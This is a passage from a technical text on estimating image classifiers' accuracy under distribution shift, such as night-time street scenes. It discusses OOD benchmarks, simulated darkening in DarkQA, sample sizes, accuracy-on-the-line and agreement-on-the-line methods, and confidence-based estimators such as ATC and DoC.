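Li and colleagues responded with distortions so odd that they should be rare even on the web. For example, they rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other pictures, cut them into bent vertical lines, covered them with stickers, or varied the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They give three pieces of evidence that these images are further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. They could readily find ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, models did worse on the new distortions, and a standard distance between sets of image features was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The lower accuracy is weak evidence by itself, since a distortion can be hard without being unfamiliar. To check that the images were not unreadable, they trained one large model further on more than 336,000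 distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the sticker images and from 88.2% to 97.8% on the checkerboard images.

The checkerboard is the only one of the six designed to test adaptation to local lighting, and it was the easiest for this model. The model may therefore perform well in scenes with patchy lamplight, but the checkerboard leaves out noise, blur and glare. The benchmark measures performance on bizarre pictures, and no one has shown that this predicts accuracy on a dark street.

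Lin and colleagues searched ordinary photographs for unfamiliar combinations of image and object, meaning objects that have little to do with the main scene or familiar objects in unusual forms. The photographs were labelled and came from four public datasets, two of them of driving. The researchers used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a text fits an image, and flagged an object if its score was below 0.05 or if the model ranked another category above it. Each test item is a yes-or-no question about whether the object is in the image, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

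| Model | Objects neither scorer flagged | Flagged by one | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The table shows that objects which two older models fail to recognise are also hard for newer ones. It is less clear whether the objects are out-of-distribution. Lin and colleagues report that image-text pairs selected by the same rules overlapped very little with the training data of 49 of 50 open models. For closed models, their evidence is the fall in accuracy, which any collection of difficult images would produce. They also chose to use two scoring models partly because most of the tested models had their lowest accuracy on the resulting set, which they took as a sign that this set was the closest to being out-of-distribution for those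 models. This reasoning makes low accuracy part of the definition of out-of-distribution. However, the choice of scoring models mattered little, since replacing one or both changed the accuracy of the four models they tried by about 2 points at most.

Much of this difficulty disappears once the engineers label night images from the city's own streets. They can then measure the model's accuracy on those streets, whatever it was trained on, as long as the test images weren't in the training data. Photographs taken after the model's release meet that condition. The training data matter again if the engineers want to apply the result to another city or explain it.

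They should also test the model with the exact prompt it will receive in use. When Lin and colleagues added a request to work through the question step by step, Gemini's accuracy on the hardest objects rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects fell from 92.0% to 78.1%.

### Four sources of labelled images

| Source | Main cost | Main distortion | Usual error in the estimate |
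|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs from the condition | Collecting and labelling them | The rule for which images to keep | Too high if annotators drop unclear images |
| Photographs that some model got wrong | Many labelled candidates for each image kept | Far too many failures | Too low, above all for the model that did the selecting |
| Digital corruption of old photographs | Almost nothing, since the labels carry over | One factor at a time, at an arbitrary strength | Either direction |
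| Simulated or generated scenes | Building the generator and checking it against reality | Missing or invented detail | Often too high where glare, noise and blur are missing |

New photographs are the most trustworthy source, but results on them still depend on small decisions about how they are collected. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2, a new test set of 10,000 images, by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

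The likely cause was the rule for keeping images. At least ten workers judged each candidate image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who agreed that it showed the named object. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from one pool of candidates and reviewed all three by hand to remove wrong labels.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
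|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest-scoring images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

This choice, which few readers of a test report would notice, therefore changed accuracy by 14 points. Even the attempt to match frequencies went wrong, according to *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), because a handful of workers can't measure an image's frequency exactly. Suppose the pool holds three times as many images with a true frequency of 0.5 as with 0.7. Among images that exactly seven of ten workers select, about 57% will belong to the 0.5 group. Keeping these images to match a target of 0.7 produces a set with a true average of about 0.59, which is harder than intended.

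ObjectNet controls more of the scene. People photographed household objects at home, and the researchers assigned the room, the object's pose and the viewpoint. This breaks the usual link between an object and its setting, but it only works for objects that people can pick up and turn over.

ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Such a set helps engineers find which kinds of image cause errors, but they can't use it to estimate accuracy under any natural condition. Suppose classifiers A and B are both right on 80% of night crops, and B fails on half of the crops that A gets wrong. On a test set made of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on night crops. Building such a set also takes a lot of labelling. If A were right 95% of the time, the engineers would have to label about 20 crops for each failure they kept.

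Digital corruptions take the least work to produce and make causes easy to separate, because the same photograph is tested with and without the change. If accuracy drops after blur is added, the blur must be the cause. However, the tester chooses the strength of the blur, and an average over five strengths doesn't match conditions on any real street. Results can also be misleading if the training images were altered in ways similar to the test images. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which some methods for improving robustness helped on ImageNet-C only for this reason.

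A program that draws a cyclist in a simulated scene can also record the cyclist's position, so the images need no manual labelling, and the engineer can control every factor. However, the simulation may leave out features of real images. Kennerley and colleagues point out that night scenes in SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, have little of the blur, noise and glare of real ones. Even so, detectors trained on daytime images scored lower for pedestrians on SHIFT's night scenes (40.4) than on real night scenes from BDD100K (50.0). Detectors trained on night images scored 49.7 and 52.1 respectively. The scenes and training sets differ, so the simulator may not be the cause, but an engineer can't assume that performance on a cleaner simulated night is an upper limit on real performance.

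### DarkQA: darkening an image step by step

Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) made the dark images in *DarkQA* by simulating what happens to light in a camera. They rendered 3,911 views from 3D scans of 52 indoor scenes and used a program to write about 9,400 multiple-choice questions, such as what type of room is shown, what colour an object is, or which object is closest. The answers come from the scans' annotations, so the labels stay correct however dark the image gets.

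Ordinary image files do not store light in proportion. They store roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, which gives more of the available values to dark tones. Park and colleagues therefore undo this step, reduce the light, and apply it again:

light = (stored value)^2.2
darker light = light / 2^s
new stored value = (darker light)^(1/2.2)

The number s counts how often the light halves. The five levels use s = 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9, which leave from a quarter to a 512th of the light. At s = 4, a stored value of 200 (on the usual scale from 0 to 255) becomes about 57. Dividing the stored value by 16 instead would give 12.5, which corresponds to about 450 times less light, and would make models appear to fail in far milder darkness than they do. At s = 9, the brightest possible value becomes 15, so the whole picture has at most 16 levels of brightness.

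A second version of each image adds noise. For this, Park and colleagues reverse more of the camera's processing, including its tone curve, colour correction and white balance, to recover an approximation of the raw sensor signal. They then add four kinds of noise:

- random variation in the number of photons, which they imitate by dividing the signal by between 100 and 300, drawing a random count for each pixel, and multiplying back up
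- electronic noise from reading the sensor, with occasional large errors and a slight colour cast
- an offset shared by each row of pixels, which shows as horizontal bands
- rounding, when the camera turns the signal into whole numbers

A simplified camera pipeline then turns the result back into an ordinary image and darkens it to the chosen level. Park and colleagues describe the noise as depending on the level, but they give only one range for the photon step. If that range applies throughout, an image with a quarter of the light can have the photon noise of a scene with a hundredth of the light. The method also darkens the whole image uniformly and leaves out pools of lamplight, headlamp glare, motion blur and any noise reduction by the camera.

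Park and colleagues checked the realism of their artificial dark images using pairs of real indoor photographs, one in normal light and one in low light, all from a single model of camera. They darkened each normal photograph and compared it with its real dark counterpart. Adding the noise barely changed the overall resemblance (a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical images rose from 0.757 to 0.785), but it brought the noise statistics much closer to the real ones, and a measure of the difference fell from 14.8 to 3.3. For estimating accuracy, it would be more useful to check whether the image models make as many errors on the artificial dark images as on the real ones, but Park and colleagues do not report this.

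Every vision-language model tested got worse as the images got darker, and worse still when noise was added. At the two darkest levels, scores of 30 to 35% were common. Random choice gives 33.35%, so these models got almost no information from the images. At the darkest level, some scored lower than GPT-4 did when given only the text of the questions. Without these two baselines, a reader might take 35% as a sign of some remaining ability.

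The errors also had a pattern. At the darkest level, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B missed 89% of the objects that were present but wrongly reported only 5% of the absent ones. It answered "living room" for 67% of rooms, twice the true share, and "black" for 88% of colour questions, though black was correct for only 15%. The room answers look like the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues described. The "black" answers may have a simpler explanation, since nearly everything in these pictures looks black.

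Software that brightens dark images before they reach the model improved results at the two darkest levels but worsened them at the three milder ones, so a city that adds such software has to repeat the test at every light level.

### Translating day into night

Another approach is to train a network to make day images look like night. CycleGAN, the method Xu used, trains on unpaired day and night images. One network turns day into night and another turns night into day. Two more are trained to distinguish the results from real photographs, and converting an image and then converting it back should return the original.

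Translated scenes contain things that uniform darkening leaves out, such as lit tail lamps and reflections on the road. But nobody controls how dark they are, and the network can add or remove objects, which makes the daylight label wrong. One of Xu's examples has a patch of green noise in the sky.

Training results give some idea of how closely translated images resemble real night photographs. Adding translated scenes to the day-only training set raised Xu's night score from 31.8% to 37.9%, still below the 41.9% that came from including 5,000 real night scenes. In a comparison by Kennerley and colleagues, a detector trained on daytime images scored 22.1 at night, and one trained on night images scored 23.9. Adding translated images to the daytime training set gave 22.6 with one translation method and 22.9 with another, but one of the two methods lowered the score for trucks from 30.7 to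 23.2. Neither study tested whether accuracy on translated images matches accuracy on real ones. The translation method also needs real night photographs to learn from. Xu used 4,386, and a city with that many could label a few hundred of them and measure night accuracy directly.

### How many images each condition needs

For n independent images and a true accuracy p, the 95% margin of error is about

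h = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), so n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/h²

The margin is widest at p = 50%, where 385 images give a margin of 5 points, 3,000 give about 1.8 points, and the 10,000 in ImageNet-V2 give about 1 point. At 90% accuracy, 385 images give about 3 points. Engineers need other methods for failures too rare to turn up in a few hundred images.

Each condition needs its own 385 images. Suppose a night test has 3,000 crops, of which 60 show wet roads without lamps, and the classifier is right on 90% of the other crops and 50% of those 60. Its overall accuracy is 89.2%, with a margin of about 1 point, and the failure on wet roads can't be detected from that figure. Accuracy measured on the 60 crops alone has a margin of almost 13 points. Testing ten conditions with 385 images each takes 3,850 labels and covers the rare conditions far better than 3,850 random night crops would. How to combine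 the ten results depends on how often each condition occurs, which is a matter for the safety evaluation.

Comparing two conditions takes more images than testing one. With 385 images in each, the margin on the difference is about 7 points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 770 in each. With 20 conditions, on average one of the 95% intervals will miss the true value, so the engineers should retest the condition with the worst result on fresh images before redesigning anything because of it.

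The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but crops from the same few seconds of video are not. If the crops come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n crops carry as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 crops from each clip and a correlation of 0.3, 385 crops are equivalent to about 57 independent crops. It is better to label one crop from each of 385 clips, spread over many cameras and nights. DarkQA may have the same problem, because its 9,400 questions come from 52 scenes.

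### Errors that more images do not remove

The crops that annotators find hardest to label are often the ones the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 40 of 400 night crops are too dark to label with confidence, and the classifier is right on 324 of the other 360. If the engineers drop the 40, they report 90% accuracy. If a thermal camera later shows that the classifier was right on only 16 of the 40, its accuracy on all 400 is 85%. Asking annotators to guess the dark crops' labels usually lowers the estimate, because even a perfect classifier scores only 95% when 5% of the labels are wrong. Guessing can also raise the estimate if annotators and classifier both take every dark upright shape for a pedestrian. With a fixed street camera, annotators can easily check a dark crop against a daytime image of the same spot, which will show whether the shape is a permanent object such as a parking meter.

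People draw different conclusions from the score when there is no human baseline. Park and colleagues also darkened the images in an existing set of open-ended questions about indoor scenes, then gave the questions with the darkened images to GPT-4o and to people.

| Light left | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.0% | 85.1% |
| 1/16 | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| 1/181 | 66.8% | 50.7% |

The model lost 8 points and people lost 34, so much of what the questions asked about was no longer visible to people. The first column of scores alone would make the loss look like the model's fault. By contrast, in a small experiment by Recht and colleagues, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the original ones, which suggests a weakness in the models. A human baseline helps engineers decide whether to improve the classifier or install a better lamp. Errors that people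 would also make still matter, because a pedestrian nobody could have seen in the picture is still in the road.

When other factors change along with darkness, engineers can measure night accuracy correctly but misjudge how much darkness affects it. CODaN's day and night photographs, for instance, also differ in where they came from. Suppose the street classifier scores 95% by day and 75% at night, but most night crops show people more than 20 metres away, and by day it scores only 85% at that distance. Darkness then accounts for about 10 of the 20 points lost, but an engineer who ignored distance would attribute all 20 to darkness. If the night crops had shown closer people than the day crops, the effect of darkness would have looked too small. To separate the effects of darkness and distance, the engineers can compare day and night crops from the same camera at the same distance, which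 requires enough labelled images in each group.

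## Predicting accuracy from how other models score

Suppose the city has night scores for several older classifiers and is considering a new one. Those scores can help predict the new classifier's night accuracy when the engineers can't measure it directly, for example because the labelled night images belong to another city that publishes only its scores, or because the new classifier is still in development. If they have the images and can run the classifier, they should score it instead. A later variant of the method needs no night labels.

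### Fitting a line through other models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on about 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks. For each pair of image sources, they trained the models independently on the first source and measured every model's accuracy on labelled images from both. They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

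Both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the range near 100%, where a rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors. On these axes, the points for many shifts lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

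Here is an example with invented numbers, in which two reference models determine the line.

| Model | Day accuracy | Night accuracy | Probit, day | Probit, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 80% | 48% | 0.84 | −0.05 |
| Reference B | 90% | 62% | 1.28 | 0.31 |
| New model | 95% | 73% (predicted) | 1.64 | 0.60 (predicted) |

The slope a is about 0.81 and b is about −0.73. A straight line through the plain percentages would have predicted 69%.

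Two reference models are too few in practice. If each night score comes from a separate set of 385 labelled images, sampling error alone gives the prediction a 95% interval from about 63% to 80%. Two points always lie on a line, so they also can't show whether the relation is straight. If it is, a third model that scores 85% by day should score about 54% at night, and a score of 40% would be a clear warning that it may not be. The reference models should cover a wide range of day accuracies, preferably on both sides of the new model's.

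Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the rescaled OOD scores that the line accounts for. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, R² was at least 0.99 on four test sets that other researchers had collected separately. The fit was similar from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 (0.996) and from older to newer satellite images (0.984). For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, R² was 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only 0.54 for networks trained from scratch.

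Changing a model's settings, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the same line. If that held for the street classifier, training it on more daylight photographs would raise its night accuracy by a predictable amount, but it would still do worse at night than by day.

None of these tests compares day with night. R² was 0.990 for artificial fog and 0.940 for artificial changes in brightness. In a test with rendered household objects, only the background textures differed, according to the appendix, although Miller and colleagues describe the lighting as altered.

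### Why the points might form a line

A simple mathematical model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Images of class y are scattered around the point y · μ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers according to the sign of θ · x, and its accuracy is

Φ(θ · μ / (‖θ‖σ)).

The fraction is the distance from the decision boundary to the centre of each class, measured in standard deviations. Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ and add a displacement of length β in a random direction Δ. The probit of the new accuracy is

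(α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ · Δ/‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the last term is close to zero. Every linear classifier then falls on the same line, with slope α/γ. If the classes were a fifth closer together at night and their scatter were unchanged, a classifier with 95% accuracy by day would score about 91% at night.

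This derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to the classifier's weights and that the scatter keeps its shape. Natural images don't scatter equally in every direction, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Adding independent noise to each pixel therefore changes the shape of the scatter. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

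That result is a problem for predicting accuracy on night images, since photon noise is also largely independent from pixel to pixel. Predictions may work better for larger photographs, because each type of corruption gave a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, though nobody had explained why.

### Shifts where the line failed

The worst natural case was Camelyon17, where models detect tumour in patches of tissue and the OOD patches come from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't help. Training with random colour changes that imitate differences in staining raised R² to 0.77, so part of the scatter probably came from how each model happened to handle colour.

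Another possible cause is that the new hospital's 85,054 patches came from only ten slides. To test whether such repetition matters, Miller and colleagues built test sets from many altered copies of CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the number of originals. The fit was poor with one or two originals per class and much better with hundreds. A night test with thousands of crops from a handful of video clips could have the same weakness.

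The problem can also lie in the ID test set. An early version of the wildlife-camera data had photographs from the same burst in both the training set and the ID test set. Fine-tuned models all got high ID scores, but their scores at new cameras varied widely, so the points formed a nearly vertical band. The city would get the same result if its validation frames came from the same seconds of video as its training frames.

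### Height above the line

A model can do better on a shifted test set because it is more accurate in general or because the shift harms it less. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a quantity they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

Here β is the curve, fitted to ordinary models, that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. It is unrelated to the β in the derivation above. If the new street classifier scored 80% at night instead of the predicted 73%, its effective robustness would be 7 points.

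Being above the line is not enough reason to choose a model. Taori and colleagues used the hardest frames from short stretches of video to test networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate alterations. These networks were 6.7 points above the line on average, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line only because their accuracy on the easier frames was also low.

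Most of the 204 ImageNet models in the study were close to the line on new photographs, including many whose developers had tried to make them robust. The main exceptions were trained on much more data, and even their gains were small. Several networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above the line. One network trained on Google's collection of 300 million images was 1.1 points above it, and another trained on the same collection was 0.2 points below.

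CLIP was a larger exception. Miller and colleagues tested two versions, both trained on 400 million captioned web images without ImageNet labels. Both were well above the line on all seven natural shifts from ImageNet. They were only slightly above it on a CIFAR-10 shift, and a classifier built on CLIP's features was about on the line for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest the satellite result may be weaker because the web contains far more photographs of everyday objects than satellite images. They also cite work in which pretrained models became more accurate but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning went on.

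A line fitted to networks trained only on daylight photographs may underestimate the accuracy of a model pretrained on images from the web. That model might score above the line only because its training images included many dark streets. Engineers would do better to fit a separate line to models with similar pretraining.

An unusually good score on one shift, such as fog, may also not carry over to another, such as night. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial corruptions was at most a weak guide to robustness on natural photographs. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in language models. They fine-tuned two families of models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, tested successive versions of each model on seven OOD sets, and subtracted the score predicted by ID accuracy from each OOD score.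 For some pairs of test sets the remainders rose and fell together, and for others they moved in opposite directions, with no consistent pattern across models.

### Replacing night labels with agreement

Fitting the line requires labelled night images, or scores from someone who has them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it from unlabelled ones. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, whether or not it is right. When ID and OOD accuracy fell on a line, ID and OOD agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and offset. The engineers can therefore proceed as follows:

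1. Measure each network's accuracy on the labelled daylight validation images.
2. For each pair of networks, find the share of daylight images and the share of unlabelled night images on which their answers match.
3. Convert these shares to probits and fit a line that predicts night agreement from day agreement.
4. If the points lie close to the line, put each network's daylight accuracy into it to estimate night accuracy.

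Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 85% of the day crops and 54% of the night crops, and another pair agrees on 92% and 66%. The line through these two points predicts 73% night accuracy for a network with 95% day accuracy. Ten networks give 45 pairs, but these are not independent evidence because the pairs share networks.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own night agreements. Let z be the probit of a network's accuracy and w the probit of a pair's agreement. For networks 1 and 2,

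½(z₁ + z₂) at night = w at night + a · [½(z₁ + z₂) by day − w by day].

Every term on the right-hand side is known or estimated. Each pair of networks gives one equation, and with at least three networks, a least-squares fit estimates each one's night accuracy. The table shows how closely the two lines matched and how far off ALine-D's estimates were on average.

| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², agreement | Average error, points |
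|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.996 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.974 | 1.3 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.226 | 5.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 5.0 |

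Baek and colleagues put the error at 2 points or less where agreement is on the line, but this understates the error on CIFAR-10.2. The slopes of the agreement and accuracy lines differ more there than on any other shift with a good fit. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 88% and the accuracy line 84%. Even so, ALine-D was more accurate than the confidence threshold of Garg and colleagues on eight of the ten shifts compared.

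The engineers also can't use one shift's line for another shift that merely seems similar, because the slopes can differ. At 95% ID accuracy, the line for fog predicts 87% accuracy and the line for snow predicts 83%.

Someone with only one network can save copies of it during training and compare the copies' predictions. With this method, Baek and colleagues estimated accuracy with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The method appears to work only for neural networks. With random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods, the agreement line had a different slope or offset from the accuracy line.

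### Why agreement is related to accuracy

Agreement and accuracy have a simpler connection in a special case, which Baek and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. Train many copies of one network on the same data, changing only the random seed. If the copies' combined votes are calibrated, the average agreement between two copies equals their average accuracy:

E[agreement of h and h′] = E[accuracy of h]

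This is the generalisation disagreement equality. To see why it holds, take a group of crops for which 80% of the copies answer "pedestrian" and 20% answer "none of these". Calibrated votes mean that 80% of these crops show pedestrians. Two random copies agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A random copy is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 68%.

At night the votes may no longer be calibrated. If they were still split 80 to 20 but only 30% of the crops showed pedestrians, agreement would stay at 68% while accuracy fell to 38%. In the comparison by Baek and colleagues, using the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate gave average errors of 2.6 to 9 percentage points. Agreement-on-the-line, which covers networks with different architectures, requires agreement and accuracy to change in the same way between day and night, though no theory yet explains why they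 should. It does not require the two to be equal or the votes to be calibrated.

That requirement fails when the networks share a mistake. In the earlier example, the 400 dark shapes at the kerb were people in world A and posts in world B. If ten networks label all 400 "pedestrian" and differ only on some of the 600 lit crops, their agreement is equally high in both worlds, but each network is 40 points less accurate in world B. Adding more networks doesn't help if they learned the same cue from the same daylight photographs. Yu and colleagues found in ODP-Bench that agreement predicted accuracy poorly on several datasets where a misleading cue, such as the background, was correlated with the label in training.

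### When a higher day score means a lower night score

If the line has a positive slope, the city can at least choose the model with the best day score. But Teney and colleagues (2022) report inverse correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and Liang and colleagues (2023) report curved relationships.

Shortcuts can make night accuracy fall and then rise as day accuracy improves. Suppose most cyclists in the daylight photographs ride on a painted lane, and the paint is invisible at night. As networks learn to rely on the paint, their day accuracy might rise from 60% to 80% while their night accuracy falls from 45% to 35%. Better networks that also learn the shape of a bicycle might reach 95% by day and 70% at night. Engineers who had tested only the weaker networks would see a downward slope and might reject the best model.

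The way a test set is built can also make the relation nonlinear. Taori and colleagues found that on ImageNet-A, a set of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among models above that level, ImageNet-A accuracy rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

Wrong labels can also make the correlation negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that label noise can be enough when combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the right answer. For example, a network might fit a mislabelled crop by attaching weight to a sticker on one particular pole. This does little harm by day, when the sticker looks the same in every crop, but at night headlamps change how it looks and the weight causes errors. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on OOD error for linear classifiers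 under such conditions, and find that shortcuts can have the same effect when models learn them in place of more complex features that do indicate the class.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found no useful line for text classifiers under provenance shift, where the relation between an example's source and its label changes. The street equivalent would be training on one camera with pedestrians in 20% of its crops and another with pedestrians in 80%, then swapping the proportions. A network that had learned to recognise the camera would make many mistakes after the swap. Across five training runs, ID accuracy on the combination of source and label where the classifier did worst did not predict the equivalent OOD accuracy.

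However, five runs of the same recipe are a weak test of the line because their ID scores hardly differ, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models with a wide range of accuracies. The result does show that the city shouldn't rely on small differences in day score to pick the best of several near-identical networks.

Tan and colleagues had more success fitting a line for a single model. They varied the strength of the link between source and label in the test set, and plotted accuracy against it on a logarithmic scale. R² was 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on their three main datasets. The city could do the same for the two cameras by resampling its labelled daylight crops, but this would account only for the changed proportions, not the darkness.

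### Whether engineers can recognise the bad cases

Defenders of the method can reply that these failures can be detected. Baek and colleagues recommend checking whether agreement is on the line, which requires no labels for the night images. The check flagged their two difficult datasets, Camelyon17 and the wildlife cameras, where the R² for agreement was only 0.226 and 0.424. Engineers can also find some causes by inspection, such as near-duplicate images, heavy sensor noise or a test set selected by one model's errors.

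A poor fit is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but a good fit is much weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. On CIFAR-10.2, the R² for agreement was 0.996, yet the average error was still 3.9 points. The check also gives the same result in worlds A and B, so networks can pass it in both even though the estimate may be wrong by 40 points in one of them.

Pretrained models make shared mistakes harder to rule out. Classifiers fine-tuned from the same web-trained network share most of their training, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. In one comparison by Yu and colleagues, on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, agreement was better at ranking networks by accuracy when they had been pretrained on labelled images than when they had started from CLIP or from MoCo, which learns without labels.

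A small number of labels can reveal a large shared mistake. The engineers can randomly pick 100 night crops on which all the networks agree and have someone label them. In world B, the networks would be wrong on about 40 of the 100.

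## Estimating one model's accuracy from unlabelled images

Methods that compare networks require several networks, or at least several saved copies of one. Engineers who have only the finished street classifier can still try to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled night crops, using a labelled validation set of daylight crops. They run the classifier on both sets and look for a property of its outputs that tracks accuracy on the daylight crops and might also do so on the night crops.

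For each crop, the classifier's last layer produces one number per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. With logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the top answer's confidence from 83% to 58% but doesn't change which answer ranks first. In temperature scaling, engineers choose the T that makes confidence match accuracy on the daylight validation set. Garg and colleagues found that scaling first usually made label-free estimates more accurate. On new photographs of ImageNet's classes, it cut the average error of plain average confidence from 18.1 points to 6.0.

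### Two ways of using confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Score every daylight validation crop, for example by the classifier's confidence.
2. Find the threshold t at which the share of crops scoring below t equals the classifier's error rate on those crops.
3. Take the share of night crops that score at or above t as the estimate of night accuracy.

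Guillory and colleagues proposed difference of confidences (DoC) in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). In its simplest form, it subtracts the drop in average confidence from the daylight accuracy:

estimated accuracy = daylight accuracy − (average daylight confidence − average night confidence)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 crops in each set.

| | Day | Night |
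|---|---|---|
| Confident crops | 800, at 90% | 500, at 90% |
| Unsure crops | 200, at 65% | 500, at 50% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 80% | unknown |

The model's error rate on daylight crops is 20%, so the threshold for average thresholded confidence (ATC) must have 200 of the 1,000 daylight crops below it. A threshold of 75% confidence meets this condition. Half of the night crops are below 75%, so ATC estimates 50% accuracy at night. Average confidence is 15 points lower on the night crops than on the daylight crops, so difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts 15 points from the daylight accuracy of 80% and estimates 65%.

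Sorting both sets by confidence and comparing them rank by rank shows why the two estimates differ. Of the 1,000 crops, 500 stay at 90%, 300 fall from 90% to 50%, and 200 fall from 65% to 50%. ATC counts each of the 300 crops that cross the threshold as one extra error, so its estimate drops by 30 points. DoC counts each of those crops as 0.4 of an error and each of the 200 that fall from 65% as 0.15, for a total of 150 extra errors, so its estimate drops by 15 points. If the night crops at 50% confidence were at 74% instead, DoC would estimate 77% accuracy and ATC would still estimate 50%.

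ATC does not require every answer above the threshold to be right. By day, the classifier might be right on 720 of the 800 confident crops and 80 of the 200 unsure ones. The 80 confident errors then cancel the 80 unsure successes. In general,

ATC estimate − true accuracy = (share confident and wrong) − (share unsure and right).

ATC therefore assumes that these two shares are still equal at night. DoC assumes that the classifier's overconfidence, 5 points in this example, stays the same.

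Suppose the classifier is still right on 90% of its confident night crops. The ATC estimate is then correct only if the classifier is right on 10% of the unsure ones, and the DoC estimate only if it is right on 40%. Random guessing among four classes would get about 25%, so an accuracy of 10% would require a systematic mistake, such as calling every post a pedestrian. Labelling 100 of the unsure crops would show which figure is closer.

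Garg and colleagues compared the methods on real networks after temperature scaling. The version of ATC shown here uses negative entropy, Σ p_j log p_j, as its score, which takes into account all the probabilities instead of just the largest. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
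| CIFAR-10 with digital corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, unseen kinds of each class | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen kinds of each class | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes stay the same but include new kinds of members, as if a network had been trained on some dog breeds and tested on others. A network trained only on pedestrians in daylight has a similar problem at night, so the 0.8 points in the first row would be a poor guide to the error the city should expect.

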